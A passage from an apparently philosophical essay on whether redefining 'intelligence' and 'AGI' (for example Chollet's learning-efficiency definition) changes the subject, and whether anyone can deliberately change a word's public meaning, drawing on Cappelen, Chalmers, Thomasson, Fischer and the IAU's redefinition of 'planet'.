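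Philosophers have made similar replies to Cappelen's case against "democracy". Kazankov examines the argument that we should abandon a word when it refers to something other than what its users, on reflection, want it to refer to. He concludes that we should do so only under "relatively demanding conditions", and he would keep "democracy". Chalmers, as a concept pluralist, also thinks that few concepts are bad enough to discard.

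Most critics of "intelligence" and "AGI" could agree with Chalmers, because they don't propose abandoning the terms completely. Gatley wants teachers to stop using "intelligence" in schools, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. A forecaster could accept both proposals and still predict when AGI will arrive. Vallor could not accept such predictions, because she wants the concept removed from research and policy altogether. She would have to show that AGI forecasts are useless even when the forecaster says exactly which abilities they cover.

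## Whether a redefinition changes the subject

People who stop using the word "intelligence", or coin a replacement for it, can admit that they have changed the subject. Keeping the word but changing its meaning is more awkward, because other people go on asking their old questions with it and may not notice that the answers are now about something else.

P. F. Strawson raised this objection in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted philosophers to replace vague everyday concepts with more exact ones. Strawson thought an exact concept would not help someone puzzled by an everyday one. He wrote that to offer such a person the rules for a scientific concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject" (quoted in Kocurek, *What Topic Continuity Problem?*).

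Suppose a hospital manager asks whether GPT-6 Astra is intelligent. A researcher who follows François Chollet in defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills replies that Astra can master unfamiliar puzzle games in about half as many actions as a typical person. The manager may have wanted to know whether Astra understands what patients write, or whether it can already do difficult work. If so, the researcher's reply is true but answers a different question, which is easy to miss because they both use the same word.

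Kocurek separates two versions of the objection. Both rest on the premises that a redesigned concept is a new concept and that switching to a new concept changes the topic. In the first version, conceptual engineering is therefore impossible, because it was supposed to improve how we talk about the same topic. In the second, it is possible but bad, because it leaves the original question unanswered and can confuse or deceive people. Philosophers have denied each of these steps. Chollet's definition is a useful test of their replies because it keeps the word "intelligence" but drops part of what people mean by it, the ability someone already has.

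### Topics broader than meanings

Herman Cappelen argues that a word's meaning can change without changing the topic. He holds that topics are "more coarse-grained than extensions and intensions", so people can discuss the same topic even when their words apply to different things. His evidence is how we report speech. Belleri (2021), in *Downplaying the change of subject objection to conceptual engineering*, gives the example of two people who say that Serena is strong, one comparing her with tennis players and the other with celebrities. They have different standards of strength, but we can truly report that both said Serena is strong. In the same way, we can say that Alan Turing and Chollet both wrote about machine intelligence.

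Belleri objects that such reports become unreliable when precision matters. A United Nations convention defines torture as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering, for example to get information. A 2002 US Justice Department memorandum required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a bodily function. If a prisoner's treatment caused organ failure, officials using either definition would say that he was tortured. If he suffered terribly but his organs stayed intact, they would contradict each other. A journalist comparing the officials' statements in the first case could therefore reasonably insist that they never said quite the same thing.

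"Intelligent" raises the same problem. If a system is highly skilled and also learned quickly, a follower of Chollet and someone who cares only about skill will both call it intelligent, and a newspaper can report that they agree. But they would disagree about a system that needed a hundred times as much practice to reach the same skill. Whether they had agreed about the first system depends on how much detail the newspaper's reader needs.

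Sawyer raises a further objection in *The role of concepts in fixing language*. When we count two people who use "strong" differently as saying the same thing, their standards usually pick out many of the same people, but a redefinition may leave no overlap. For example, scientists once defined atoms as indivisible and now hold that they are divisible. Nothing fits both descriptions, but scientists were talking about atoms throughout. Chollet's definition is less extreme, since people still qualify as intelligent and calculators do not. But Sawyer's example suggests that Cappelen has shown that topics can survive a change of meaning but has not explained how.

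In *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, Cappelen answers that critics are looking for the wrong kind of explanation. He thinks a topic lasts in the same way as a society or a tradition, because its stages are causally connected, even if no single feature lasts throughout. He adds that whether two people share a topic depends partly on how the people in a conversation treat them, and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them. On this account, Chollet is discussing intelligence, since his work grew out of earlier research on the subject and other researchers treat it as a contribution. The hospital manager, who has different interests, can fairly say that he is not discussing what she asked about.

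Cappelen can therefore explain why both reactions seem right, but he gives little help to someone who has to choose between them. The philosopher Tristram McPherson made a similar complaint in a comment that Cappelen quotes. McPherson was tempted to accept Cappelen's account of the everyday phrase "same topic" and conclude that philosophers need a more useful notion.

Huetter-Almerigi (2022) argues in *Do you value topic-continuity?* that if meanings don't settle whether a topic has changed, the reasons for wanting it to stay the same have to be practical. Sally Haslanger prefers to keep shared words such as "marriage" and "parent" while changing their meaning, because people use them to coordinate their lives. Rachel Sterken thinks confusion can sometimes do good, since it makes speakers examine their words. Chen and colleagues had something like this effect when they announced in *Nature*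 that language models already had human-level intelligence, because their critics had to spell out what else they thought intelligence required. This sort of confusion is a bigger problem for a manager deciding what to buy than for philosophers.

### Keeping the function

Haslanger and others hold that a concept can survive a change in meaning if it keeps its function. Haslanger's example, as Belleri reports it, is "family". Over recent decades people have applied the word to more kinds of household, but they still use it to keep track of how people organise domestic life, including intimacy, raising children and passing on property. Haslanger concludes that a single concept has evolved.

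People call someone intelligent partly to predict how that person will cope with unfamiliar problems. Chollet's definition serves this purpose well because it concerns how readily a system learns something new. A defender of the function reply can therefore say that Chollet improved the concept of intelligence rather than replacing it.

But "intelligence" has had several other functions. Schools have used it to select and support pupils, and Henry Goddard used it to rank people. In ordinary conversation, we also use the word to sum up what someone can already do. People could use one word for all these purposes as long as they believed that one kind of judgement would serve them all.

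The functions of "intelligent" can conflict when we apply the word to machines. Imagine that one system reads X-rays from a hospital's present scanner with 95% accuracy, but would need 100,000 labelled images to adapt to a new scanner. Another is 85% accurate and would need only 500. The first is more intelligent if the word's function is to sum up present ability, and the second is if its function is to predict how well a system will adapt. Chollet's definition keeps the predictive function and gives up the other, so we cannot use "sameness of function" to decide whether he has kept the concept.

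Some philosophers try to pick out one function of a concept that a redefinition must preserve to avoid changing the subject. Michael Prinzing looks to the uses that a concept was originally designed for, whether or not anyone designed it on purpose. This works better for "AGI" than for "intelligence", because there is a record of why researchers adopted the term. But if the original function of the concept behind IQ was to rank people, then by this standard a psychologist who redesigned it so that nobody could rank people with it would be changing the subject, and most of us would welcome the change. People sometimes redefine a word because they want to end its old function. Cappelen makes the general point that a function is as open to revision as anything else.

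Belleri also points out that we can describe a function broadly or narrowly. "Family" has kept its function if that function was to track domestic life, but not if it was to track domestic life under laws centred on marriage between men and women. Almost any redefinition of "intelligence" preserves the function of assessing minds, but no definition for machines preserves the function of comparing schoolchildren of the same age. The function reply is more useful as a demand that reformers say which of a word's functions they mean to keep and which to drop.

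### A fixed concept behind a changing word

Sawyer distinguishes a word's linguistic meaning from the concept it expresses. The linguistic meaning depends on how a community uses the word, so it can change. The concept depends on our relation to some property in the world, and it stays fixed while the community's beliefs change. Physicists could therefore discover that the old definition of "atom" was false, instead of merely adopting another one. On this view, Chollet may have corrected a mistake about intelligence, and people who equate intelligence with skill may be as wrong as those who thought atoms were indivisible.

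Sawyer's account lets us distinguish whether people accept a proposed definition from whether it is true, a distinction the other replies tend to blur. If companies persuaded everyone to call chatbots AGI, everyone could still be mistaken.

But this works only if there is a property for the concept to be about. Shannon Vallor denies that "general intelligence" refers to anything real. There may also be more than one such property. People called two different minerals "jade" before chemists told them apart, and a chemist who then announced that only one of them was jade would have been making a choice, not reporting a discovery. In people, skill and quick learning often go together, so past speakers may have been talking about both when they talked about intelligence. Machines can have one without much of the other. If intelligence is like jade, Chollet has chosen one of two properties, and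 Sawyer's fixed concept does not show that he chose the right one.

### What the question allowed

Belleri instead admits that a redefinition can change the subject but denies that this is always a problem. A child who asks whether fish lay eggs wants an answer that uses "fish" in its current sense. Belleri calls this a semantically conservative inquiry. In a semantically progressive inquiry, the people asking are ready to change the meaning of a key word to get a better answer.

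Her example of a progressive inquiry is the debate among astronomers about planets. From 1992 they learned that Pluto was one of many bodies in a distant belt, and in 2005 a team announced that it had discovered Eris, another large one. If Pluto was a planet, Eris and dozens of others seemed to be planets too, and the category would no longer have been useful. When astronomers met in 2006 and asked what a planet was, they wanted a new definition. Because they shared the goal of answering that question, it remained the same inquiry even though the meaning of "planet" changed.

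Chollet's paper looks like part of a progressive inquiry. He criticised existing definitions before offering his own, so readers could see that he was revising the meaning. The hospital manager's inquiry was conservative. The same definition can therefore be fair in a research paper but misleading in a sales meeting. Belleri recommends stating any change of meaning in the answer, so the researcher could have told the manager that Astra is intelligent if "intelligent" means quick to learn new games.

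Belleri accepts that some discoveries end an inquiry. Once chemists found that phlogiston did not exist, they had no reason to ask whether it was toxic. If Vallor is right about general intelligence, there should likewise be no reason to ask when machines will have it.

One weakness of this reply is that Belleri lets people reconstruct an inquiry as progressive afterwards, for instance if there is enough agreement in the relevant community. A company that has quietly lowered its standard for AGI could then say that the meaning was always open to revision. Critics would need a record of the company's earlier statements to answer this.

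Kocurek also thinks that whether a redefinition changes the subject depends on the question being asked, and suggests checking what that question holds fixed. It may be a conceptual role, such as being the meaning of a particular word, or a conceptual tool, such as a definition. Astronomers who ask what "planet" should mean are holding the role fixed and looking for a tool, so a new definition is on topic. If they ask instead what to call the things that fit the old definition, they are holding the tool fixed, so "classical planet" is on topic and a new definition of "planet" is not. Kocurek argues that the problem of changing the subject arises only when people fail to say which one they are holding fixed.

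Whether Chollet's definition of intelligence changes the subject depends on the question being asked. The definition is on topic if researchers are asking what the word "intelligence" should stand for in their work. If they have already decided to measure learning efficiency and want a name for it, calling it "intelligence" is also on topic, though "learning efficiency" might be a clearer name. The definition changes the subject if someone is asking whether a machine is intelligent in the ordinary sense.

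Being on topic is also a low standard. Eating inside an active volcano is a bad suggestion for where to have dinner, but it is still on topic. Critics of a definition of AGI commonly accuse its author of talking about something else, when they could often grant that the definition is on topic and say directly what is wrong with it.

Kocurek seems to have removed the problem for conceptual engineers talking among themselves, but Strawson was thinking of people who use an ordinary concept to ask a question and want that question answered. Kocurek replies that such questions may be fruitless, or that the ordinary concept may be too vague to give them a stable answer. Either claim has to be shown case by case. The manager's question is vague, but it matters to her patients, and "quick at puzzle games" would be a poor answer to it.

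### Counting the costs

In *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, McPherson and Plunkett (2021) apply conceptual engineering to the phrase "topic continuity". They ask what it would be useful for philosophers to mean by the phrase, and propose that it should track what people lose when an old word gets a new meaning. They list six things we might reasonably want to preserve. Chollet's definition does well on some of them and badly on others.

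| What people may want to preserve | How Chollet's definition does |
|---|---|
| Successful communication | Badly outside research, where many listeners take "more intelligent" to mean "more able" |
| Real disagreements instead of verbal ones | Badly, for example in arguments about whether a chess program is intelligent |
| Easy reporting of what others said | Well, since we can say that Turing and Chollet both had views about machine intelligence |
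| The content of the word | Partly, since people still qualify, but highly skilled slow learners do worse |
| What mattered in earlier use | Well for predicting how someone will adapt, badly for judging present ability |
| Familiar inferences | We can still infer that an intelligent person will learn a job quickly, but not that she can do it now |

According to McPherson and Plunkett, the weights of these six considerations, and how much continuity is enough, depend on the interests of the people in the conversation. Researchers comparing learning methods may care most about predicting how systems adapt, and they can truly say that Chollet has kept to the topic. Journalists who need the public to understand them can truly say that he has changed it.

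A list of what each audience would lose doesn't settle whether Chollet changed the subject, but it is more useful than a single verdict because it shows what has to be explained to whom. McPherson and Plunkett also treat continuity of topic as only one consideration among others. When people reclaim a slur and give it a harmless meaning, breaking with the old topic may be part of the aim.

### Barring the word

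Changes of meaning do particular damage when people don't notice them and argue as if they disagreed about the world. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, begins with an old example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. People who disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel have nothing left to argue about once they see that the answer depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

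Chalmers calls a dispute verbal, roughly, when people seem to disagree about the world only because they disagree about what a word means. To test for this, he bars the word and asks the parties to state their disagreement without it. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed his former wife. But if two people know the same astronomy and disagree about whether Pluto is a planet, they will struggle to state their disagreement without the word "planet". Many disputes are partly verbal and partly about facts.

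When each side has a definition, Chalmers gives each definition a separate name and asks what the two sides still disagree about. He allows an exception for words so basic that nobody can express the disagreement without them, as might be true of a language's only moral word. "AGI" is not that basic, since English has plenty of other words for what machines can do.

A verbal dispute can still be worth having. Chalmers notes that a great deal may depend on whether something counts as marriage or torture. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, call many such disputes metalinguistic negotiations. Each speaker recommends a way of using a word by using it that way, usually without mentioning the word or offering a definition. For example, Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are cooking, and Oscar says that it is spicy while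 Callie says that it isn't. They may agree exactly about how hot it tastes. But cooks don't usually add more spice to a dish that everyone calls spicy, so by arguing over the word they are deciding what to do with the chili.

They contrast this case, in which Oscar and Callie are setting a standard of their own, with a dispute about how people already use a word. A visitor who asks what counts as tall in a foreign country might hear, "Well, around here, Feynman is tall." If another local denies it, the two may be disagreeing about a standard that exists independently of their conversation, and either could be wrong about it.

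### An arrival claim put to the test

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought that AGI might have arrived with Astra, and Gary Marcus denied that the results proved it. They could both be right, because something can be true before anyone has proved it. But suppose Brockman went on to say that Astra is AGI, and Marcus that it isn't.

If we stop using the term "AGI", some of the disagreement may remain. Marcus expected Astra to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. If Brockman expects it to handle them reliably, they disagree about a fact, which a definition of "AGI" won't settle.

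Suppose the trials are over and both men accept the results, which show that Astra is superb at mathematics and games but unreliable at office work. OpenAI describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Let "overall AGI" mean a system smarter than people on the whole, and "reliable AGI" one that can be trusted with the full range of open-ended tasks, which seems closer to what Marcus has in mind. The two men might agree that Astra is overall AGI but not reliable AGI, and any remaining dispute over whether it is *AGI* would then be verbal.

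They might well carry on, because each could have reasons for wanting the plain name to go to one kind of system. Marcus could say that if people call Astra AGI, managers will trust it with work it can't do. Brockman could say that if people refuse to, the public will underestimate how much has changed. They would then be negotiating over the word. Their response to a survey of how most speakers use "AGI" would be one sign of this. The survey should settle a disagreement that was only about current usage, but if they were negotiating, the man whose sense was less common could accept the result and say that most speakers ought to change.

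| Point at issue | Kind of disagreement | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Can Astra do open-ended work reliably? | Factual | Trials in real workplaces |
| Do most speakers call a system with large gaps AGI? | Factual, about current usage | A survey |
| Is Astra AGI, once everyone accepts the results? | Verbal | Separate names for the two standards |
| Which standard should get the name "AGI"? | About how to use the word | Arguments about purposes and effects on listeners |

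The negotiation raises further questions of fact. Psychologists could test, for example, whether managers trust a model more when its maker calls it AGI. But such evidence can't show how much misplaced trust matters compared with misplaced complacency, so the two men could know everything about the word's effects and still disagree.

Not every argument about AGI is a negotiation over the word. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for genuine disputes about values. Two people who agree on a definition of AGI can still disagree about whether a company should release a dangerous model, and barring the word would not change their dispute.

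### Moving the goalposts

AI developers often complain that critics raise the standard for intelligence each time a machine meets it. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a fixed definition of AGI partly for this reason. The complaint conflates changing the test with changing its purpose.

A test can become worse evidence of an ability while the definition of that ability stays the same. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 systems have general ability, and that 90 of these pass a certain test, along with 45 of the 900 narrow systems. Two thirds of the systems that pass (90 out of 135) are general. Later, companies train their models for the test, and 540 of the narrow systems pass. Now only one in seven of the systems that pass (90 out of 630) is general. An evaluator who asks for a new test at this point can still mean the same thing by "general".

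Chess is the best-known case. Once programs could play chess well but do nothing else, critics were right to stop treating it as a sign of intelligence. But those who had said that only an intelligent machine could play well had made a false prediction and ought to admit it. The ARC Prize foundation likewise changed its tests but not its definition of AGI.

A new standard changes the topic if it requires something that the old concept did not. If someone used to ask whether machines could do a wide range of tasks and now asks whether they are conscious, the question has changed from ability to experience. One way to check for such a change is to apply the new standard to clear cases of the old concept. Critics who say that a machine must make revolutionary discoveries to count as generally intelligent have set a standard that nearly every human fails. Since humans were the usual example of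 general intelligence, these critics are now talking about something else, perhaps genius. That may be worth discussing, but it does not support their earlier claim.

The charge also requires that the same person changed the standard. If one critic said in 1990 that chess required intelligence and another says today that intelligence requires independence, neither has changed their standard. Marcus said that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude was not AGI, because AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. That requirement was already in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defined AGI as "highly autonomous" systems. But for someone like Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who has always meant only breadth by "AGI", adding the requirement would change the subject.

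A redefinition can also make AGI easier to achieve. OpenAI dropped autonomy from its description of AGI, and Forrester announced a first stage of AGI that works within a single domain. Forrester could not defend its change as a correction to a poor test, because the tests were supposed to detect generality.

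## Whether the public meaning can be changed on purpose

If Greg Brockman and Gary Marcus settled their argument and agreed on what "AGI" ought to mean, its meaning in newspapers and ordinary conversation would stay the same, because they don't decide how other people use the word. Chalmers considers implementation the hardest part of conceptual engineering, and Herman Cappelen doubts that anyone can control it.

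### Cappelen's argument from externalism

Cappelen accepts semantic externalism, the view that what a word means depends partly on history, experts and the world, not only on what speakers have in mind. Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to the person or thing it was first given to, and that later speakers preserve the reference by intending to use the name as they heard it. Hilary Putnam argued that "water" applies to whatever shares the hidden nature of the stuff in our lakes, even if speakers know no chemistry. Tyler Burge argued that what experts mean by a word partly determines what everyone else means by it.

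Koch (2018), in *The Externalist Challenge to Conceptual Engineering*, shows how far Cappelen takes this. On Cappelen's view, all the speakers of a language could believe that a word applies to something, and want it to, and still be wrong. In a reply to critics, Cappelen gets from externalism to a lack of control in roughly four steps:

1. What a word applies to depends partly on how people introduced it and passed it on. Nobody can change that history, and much of it is unknowable.
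2. It also depends on how people use the word over time. For an English word that can mean billions of occasions, and no speaker controls more than a tiny share of them.
3. Even someone who knew all these facts would not know how they combine to give the word its meaning.
4. So nobody can plan a change of meaning and reliably expect it to happen.

The conclusion applies only to implementation. Cappelen thinks people can still assess a word and design a better meaning for it. He compares himself to a lecturer who doesn't control how much his students learn but isn't "flailing about" either. He also thinks the lack of control is useful, because English would collapse if billions of speakers with conflicting aims could easily change it.

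The point about history fits "gold" better than "AGI". People could name gold by pointing at a sample and leave chemists to discover its nature. When researchers adopted "AGI" in 2002, there was no AGI to point at, so they had to rely on a description, which Kripke's theory also allows. The point about patterns of use applies to both words, and it is a much more serious obstacle for anyone with a new definition of AGI.

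### Control by a whole community

Cappelen says people should keep trying to improve their words anyway, much as philosophers work out what justice requires without knowing how to bring it about. Koch thinks this comparison fails because a theory of justice can guide people who have no plan for achieving justice, but not people who know they can't achieve it.

Koch answers that "control" covers several things. A typist has immediate control over which letter she types, but she can control her weight only over months. Voters control an election together, but not individually. Meeting a climate target takes many people acting over many years. Koch calls this collective long-range control, and he thinks speakers have it over what their words mean.

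He argues for this with a variation on one of Putnam's stories. In 1750 a traveller called Mary lands on a planet whose lakes contain a liquid that she can't tell from water but that is chemically different. When she says there is water on the planet, she is wrong, because she learned the word on Earth. But she settles there, and for decades she drinks the liquid and talks about it with her neighbours. When she says the same thing in old age, she seems to be right. Her word has come to refer to the local liquid, though nobody decided that it should.

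Gareth Evans and Michael Devitt revised Kripke's theory in ways that explain the change. On Evans's version, a name refers to the main source of the information a speaker associates with it. That source is water on Earth when Mary is young and the other liquid when she is old. Devitt allows for stages in between. If 70% of Mary's thoughts about "water" came from Earth and 30% from the new planet, her word would refer to each liquid to that degree. Koch concludes that a community can change what a word refers to if enough people use it in the new way for long enough.

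If he is right, companies could gradually make it true that their products are AGI by calling them AGI until most of what people associate with the word comes from those products. They would have an advantage over Mary, since no earlier examples of AGI compete with theirs. But an example alone never settles what a word means. An echidna is also a mammal and a vertebrate, and Koch suggests that the descriptions people associate with a word determine which of these kinds it refers to. Calling GPT-6 Astra AGI would not tell anyone whether it counts as AGI because it is a language model, a commercial product or a very good player of puzzle games.

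Koch's reply also helps reformers less than it may seem to. Humanity can meet a climate target if enough people act, but that doesn't mean any campaigner can get them to. Similarly, the public could give "AGI" a better meaning, but François Chollet or Dan Hendrycks might still be unable to persuade people to do so.

### Changing use instead of meaning

Several philosophers think Cappelen has worried about the wrong thing. Chalmers divides implementation into using a word in the new way oneself, getting others to do so, and making sure the word's reference changes to match. Externalism is mainly a problem for the third, and Chalmers doubts that it matters much. If everyone used "marriage" as though it covered same-sex couples, the word might still refer only to unions of men and women because of some historical link, but this would make little practical difference. Likewise, if every court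 and newspaper called a system AGI only when it could act on its own, people who want autonomy in the definition would have what they need.

Jared Riggs argues that if this sort of externalism is true, conceptual engineers want to change the effects words have when people use them, rather than their meanings, and that coordinated speakers can do this. Pinder (2019), in *Conceptual Engineering, Metasemantic Externalism and Speaker-Meaning*, focuses on what a speaker means by a word on an occasion, which can differ from what it means in the language. Chollet, for example, can use "intelligence" to mean efficiency in acquiring skills without anyone else's agreement. Sigurd Jorem adds that besides changing a word's standing meaning, reformers can rely on speaker-meaning, adjust the word's meaning within a context, or construct a new language for their purpose.

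Riggs points out that relying on speaker-meaning has a weakness, because a speaker may mean one thing while the audience goes on believing another. Readers who pictured a superhuman machine when Chen and colleagues announced human-level intelligence misunderstood them. If reform required only that speakers intend the new meaning, this would still count as a success.

Max Deutsch (2020) poses a dilemma for conceptual engineers. If they want to change what a word means in public, they don't know how, and externalism is not the root of that problem. If they only want to stipulate a meaning for their own use, they can do it easily but achieve little, which he illustrates by coining "brollop" for a desk chair with five legs.

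Eklund (2024) replies in *Conceptual engineering and conceptual innovation* that stipulating a meaning can do more than abbreviate, because it can change which question people investigate. He also distinguishes using a concept from discussing it. Researchers can ask whether Chollet's concept is better than the ordinary one even if the public never adopts it. Much of the scientific work on intelligence therefore avoids Deutsch's dilemma. But Deutsch's complaint still applies to anyone who wants newspaper readers to understand "AGI" differently, because getting other people to change how they talk is difficult on any theory of meaning.

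### Rules of use, and who enforces them

Thomasson (2021), in *Conceptual engineering*, is more hopeful because she treats words as artefacts, like forks. A fork has functions and norms of use, which are partly why it is a fork and not a comb. The norms for a word govern when speakers may apply it and what they may then infer. After zoologists narrowed "fish", people could no longer correctly infer that anything that swims in the sea is a fish, but they could now infer from "fish" how an animal breathes and reproduces.

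If meanings are norms, research on how norms change should apply to them. Thomasson draws on Cristina Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier, who hold that people follow a social norm because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. To change a norm, a reformer has to change both expectations. Public argument, government orders, or a few trendsetters whom others copy can do this. Change is easier if the new norm is not too far from the old one and people have a workable alternative to their old practice.

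Thomasson's example of success is "homophobia". The psychologist George Weinberg introduced "homophobic" in 1969, building it from familiar parts so that people could guess what it meant. The word sounded medical, which suggested that aversion to homosexuality was the disorder, at a time when many people thought homosexuality itself was one. Her example of failure is one that Cappelen uses against the optimists. The US Supreme Court defined corporations as persons, yet nobody includes corporations when counting the people in a room. Thomasson replies that this definition was too far from the ordinary one to spread, but it did change the legal standing of corporations.

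This contrast explains why redefinition is easier in a small expert group. A court controls what follows from calling something a "person" in its own proceedings, whatever other people say. Referees can send back a paper that misuses a technical term, and readers of technical papers expect definitions. Chalmers guesses that perhaps fifty people in the world work on conceptual engineering, so a speaker at a conference that many of them attend has a small chance of changing how they use the phrase "conceptual engineering". He has occasionally got philosophers to use a word his way, mostly technical terms in small communities, but he has failed much more often.

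The public meaning of a word is also harder to change when the word already has an established everyday meaning. American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual defines both "depression" and "bipolar disorder". People already used "depressed" for ordinary low spirits, and they still do, so they need the phrase "clinical depression" for the official sense. "Bipolar disorder" had no earlier everyday meaning. "Intelligence" is like "depression" in this respect. "AGI" was once like "bipolar disorder", but has since acquired several everyday meanings.

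Céline Henne likewise requires that a new meaning stay continuous with the word's existing role in inference, and that people with institutional or intellectual authority enforce it. Matthieu Queloz and Friedemann Bieber (2022), in *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, argue that a society can decide how much control over concepts to allow, and that some fields need institutions to enforce a shared technical vocabulary. That seems right, and it makes Cappelen's conclusion too general, because people may still be able to control what "intelligence" means in a journal or a statute even if they can't control what it means in English.

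### Whether people can reason with a new definition

People who accept a new definition may still fail to reason by it. *Conceptual control* (Fischer 2020) reviews experiments on the verb "see", most of which Fischer ran with Paul Engelhardt. "See" usually refers to vision, which implies that the thing seen is in front of the viewer. It can also mean "know", which implies nothing about position. Fischer and Engelhardt tested whether readers would still infer a position when "see" meant "know".

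Their participants read sentences such as "Joe sees the problems that lie ahead" and "Jack sees the problems he left behind" while an eye tracker recorded their reading times and pupil size. If "sees" here just means "knows", Jack's sentence should be more plausible, because people know more about their past than their future. In a preliminary study, participants did rate Jack's sentence as more plausible when "knows" replaced "sees". With "sees" the ratings reversed, and at "he left behind" readers slowed down and their pupils widened, which are signs of mental effort. Yet in another preliminary study, participants were highly confident that inferring a position from this use of "see" is usually a mistake.

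Fischer attributes the results to a salience bias. A word activates the features that people associate with its most common sense, and a reader who needs only some of those features has to suppress the rest. Suppression can fail when one sense is much more common than the others and the unwanted features usually occur with the needed ones. So far, researchers have found the bias for words whose dominant sense accounts for at least two thirds of their uses. Writers don't prevent the bias by announcing that they are using the word in a special sense.

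Another explanation for the "see" results is that readers disliked the clumsy mixture of looking and leaving behind. That would account for the ratings and perhaps for some of the effort. But four studies using different measures found the predicted inferences, and others found them for "zombie", which philosophers use in a technical sense, and for verbs such as "appear". So the effect is probably real, at least for quick judgements about single sentences. These studies don't show whether it persists in decisions that take weeks, such as a hospital's choice of software.

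Chollet's definition of intelligence looks easy to misread. It leaves out skill, but people who learn quickly are usually skilled too, so a reader who accepts the definition may still assume that a system described as highly intelligent is already good at difficult work. Fischer advises conceptual engineers to avoid such words or to pair them with expressions that cancel the unwanted inference. "Astra learns new games quickly but is unreliable at office work" would cancel it better than a definition in a footnote.

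Familiar theories can persist in the same way. Arvid Guterstam and colleagues asked people at what angle a tilted object would fall over. When a picture showed someone looking at the object, the answers shifted as if the gaze pushed it with a force of about a hundredth of a newton. Yet 95% of the participants rejected the idea that eyes send out beams. Someone could similarly reject the idea that intelligence is a single scale and still reason as if Astra must outperform people at every easier task because it outperforms them in mathematics.

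Wide use may reduce the problem. People now use "-phobic" for hostile attitudes more often than for medical conditions. In a first study, "homophobic" still made readers think of a mental disorder, but the association no longer affected their further judgements. Fischer treats this lingering association as an error, whereas Thomasson admired the word partly for its medical associations.

Landes and Reuter (2025), in *Conceptual Revision in Action*, tested more directly whether people take up a new concept. They tried to bring online participants' concepts of a planet and a dinosaur closer to those of experts, and measured how participants understood the words at two points in time. Participants weren't told that this was being tested, which makes it less likely that they just repeated a definition to please the experimenters. The attempt succeeded with "planet" but failed with "dinosaur".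 Deliberate revision is therefore possible outside academic discussion, but two words are too few to show why some revisions work and others fail.

The world may also have to change before a concept can. Neufeld (2024), in *Engineering Social Concepts*, describes a worry, arising from leading psychological theories, that if people's stereotypes reflect the patterns they see around them, a new definition won't remove a stereotype while those patterns stay the same. The patterns people see in machines are changing, since everyday users of language models find them very good at one task and poor at the next. Those users might learn to distinguish skill from quick learning more from that experience than from any definition.

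None of these experiments used "intelligence" or "AGI", so they can suggest what to test but not predict the results. "Intelligence" probably resembles "see" more closely, because it is an old word with a strong stereotype. The senses of "AGI" may be too evenly matched for the same bias to arise.

### How astronomers redefined "planet"

"Planet", the word that Landes and Reuter managed to revise, is also the best-known case of an official redefinition. In August 2006 the International Astronomical Union (IAU), the professional body that assigns official names to objects in space, voted to define a planet in our solar system as a body that orbits the Sun, has enough mass for gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last test, so the IAU put it in a new category, the dwarf planets.

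The IAU controlled official names and classifications. It had no power over schools, museums or newspapers, but these institutions generally defer to astronomers about the solar system, and the list of eight planets soon became standard in teaching. The change also met Bicchieri and Mercier's conditions. It reclassified one of nine familiar objects, and "dwarf planet" gave people something else to call it.

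The public adopted the new definition less completely. Some of Pluto's admirers still promote a concept of planet that includes it. Long after the vote, the judgements of Landes and Reuter's participants did not yet match the astronomers' definition, which left the researchers something to revise. An official body can therefore change what textbooks say within a few years without fully changing the concept many people hold.

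No organisation has the authority over "AGI" that the IAU has over "planet". Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the ARC Prize foundation and Hendrycks's group have each published a definition, and none of them can overrule the others. Burge's kind of externalism seems to offer a way round this, since it implies that changing how experts use a word should change what it means for everyone. Bartoli, in *Social externalism and the implementation challenge*, argues that this route meets serious obstacles when a term matters socially or politically. One clear obstacle for "AGI" is that the experts disagree with one another, and many of them work for companies with a financial stake in the definition, whereas no company had such a stake in Pluto's classification.

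### How the use of "AGI" has changed

Musser describes how the term "AGI" moved from technical papers to Silicon Valley, where it has steered trillions of dollars in investment and fed fears that machines will displace people. He also notes that after earlier advances, such as programs that won at chess and Go, the field redrew the line between human and machine to keep the two apart, whereas the leading AI companies now try to remove it.

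The newer uses combine generality with superhuman ability. Even Ben Goertzel, one of the early researchers who distinguished the two, now judges Astra by more than its breadth. He told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

Musser's evidence comes largely from interviews with insiders who have taken sides, so it shows how they perceive the change better than it shows how most people talk. Counting how often each sense is used would be more informative. Fischer and Engelhardt classified random samples of 1,000 sentences to find out how often "see" is about vision. Somebody could do the same for "AGI" in each year's newspapers, which would also show whether any one sense accounts for two thirds of its uses.

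Probably no published definition of AGI has entered common use. If Thomasson is right about norms, a definition has succeeded when people follow it without naming its author and correct others who depart from it. The definition in OpenAI's charter fails this test even at OpenAI, which has since dropped the requirement that AGI be highly autonomous. One journalist adopted the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues but illustrated it with a much higher standard. The press reports Shane Legg's forecasts of "minimal AGI" but presents the phrase as his own term. The clearest success was a private definition, the profit target that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. It could bind the two companies just as a legal definition of "person" binds a court, though hardly anyone else would take "AGI" to mean that.

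The use of "AGI" has nevertheless changed a great deal, which gives some support to each side of the dispute about whether people can control what words mean. Cappelen can point out that nobody proposed combining generality with superhuman ability in the term's meaning, and that careful definitions have had little effect on this combination. Thomasson can reply that executives are trendsetters, and that listeners learn from their announcements what they may call AGI. But trendsetters who don't define a word can spread its use without making its meaning clearer.

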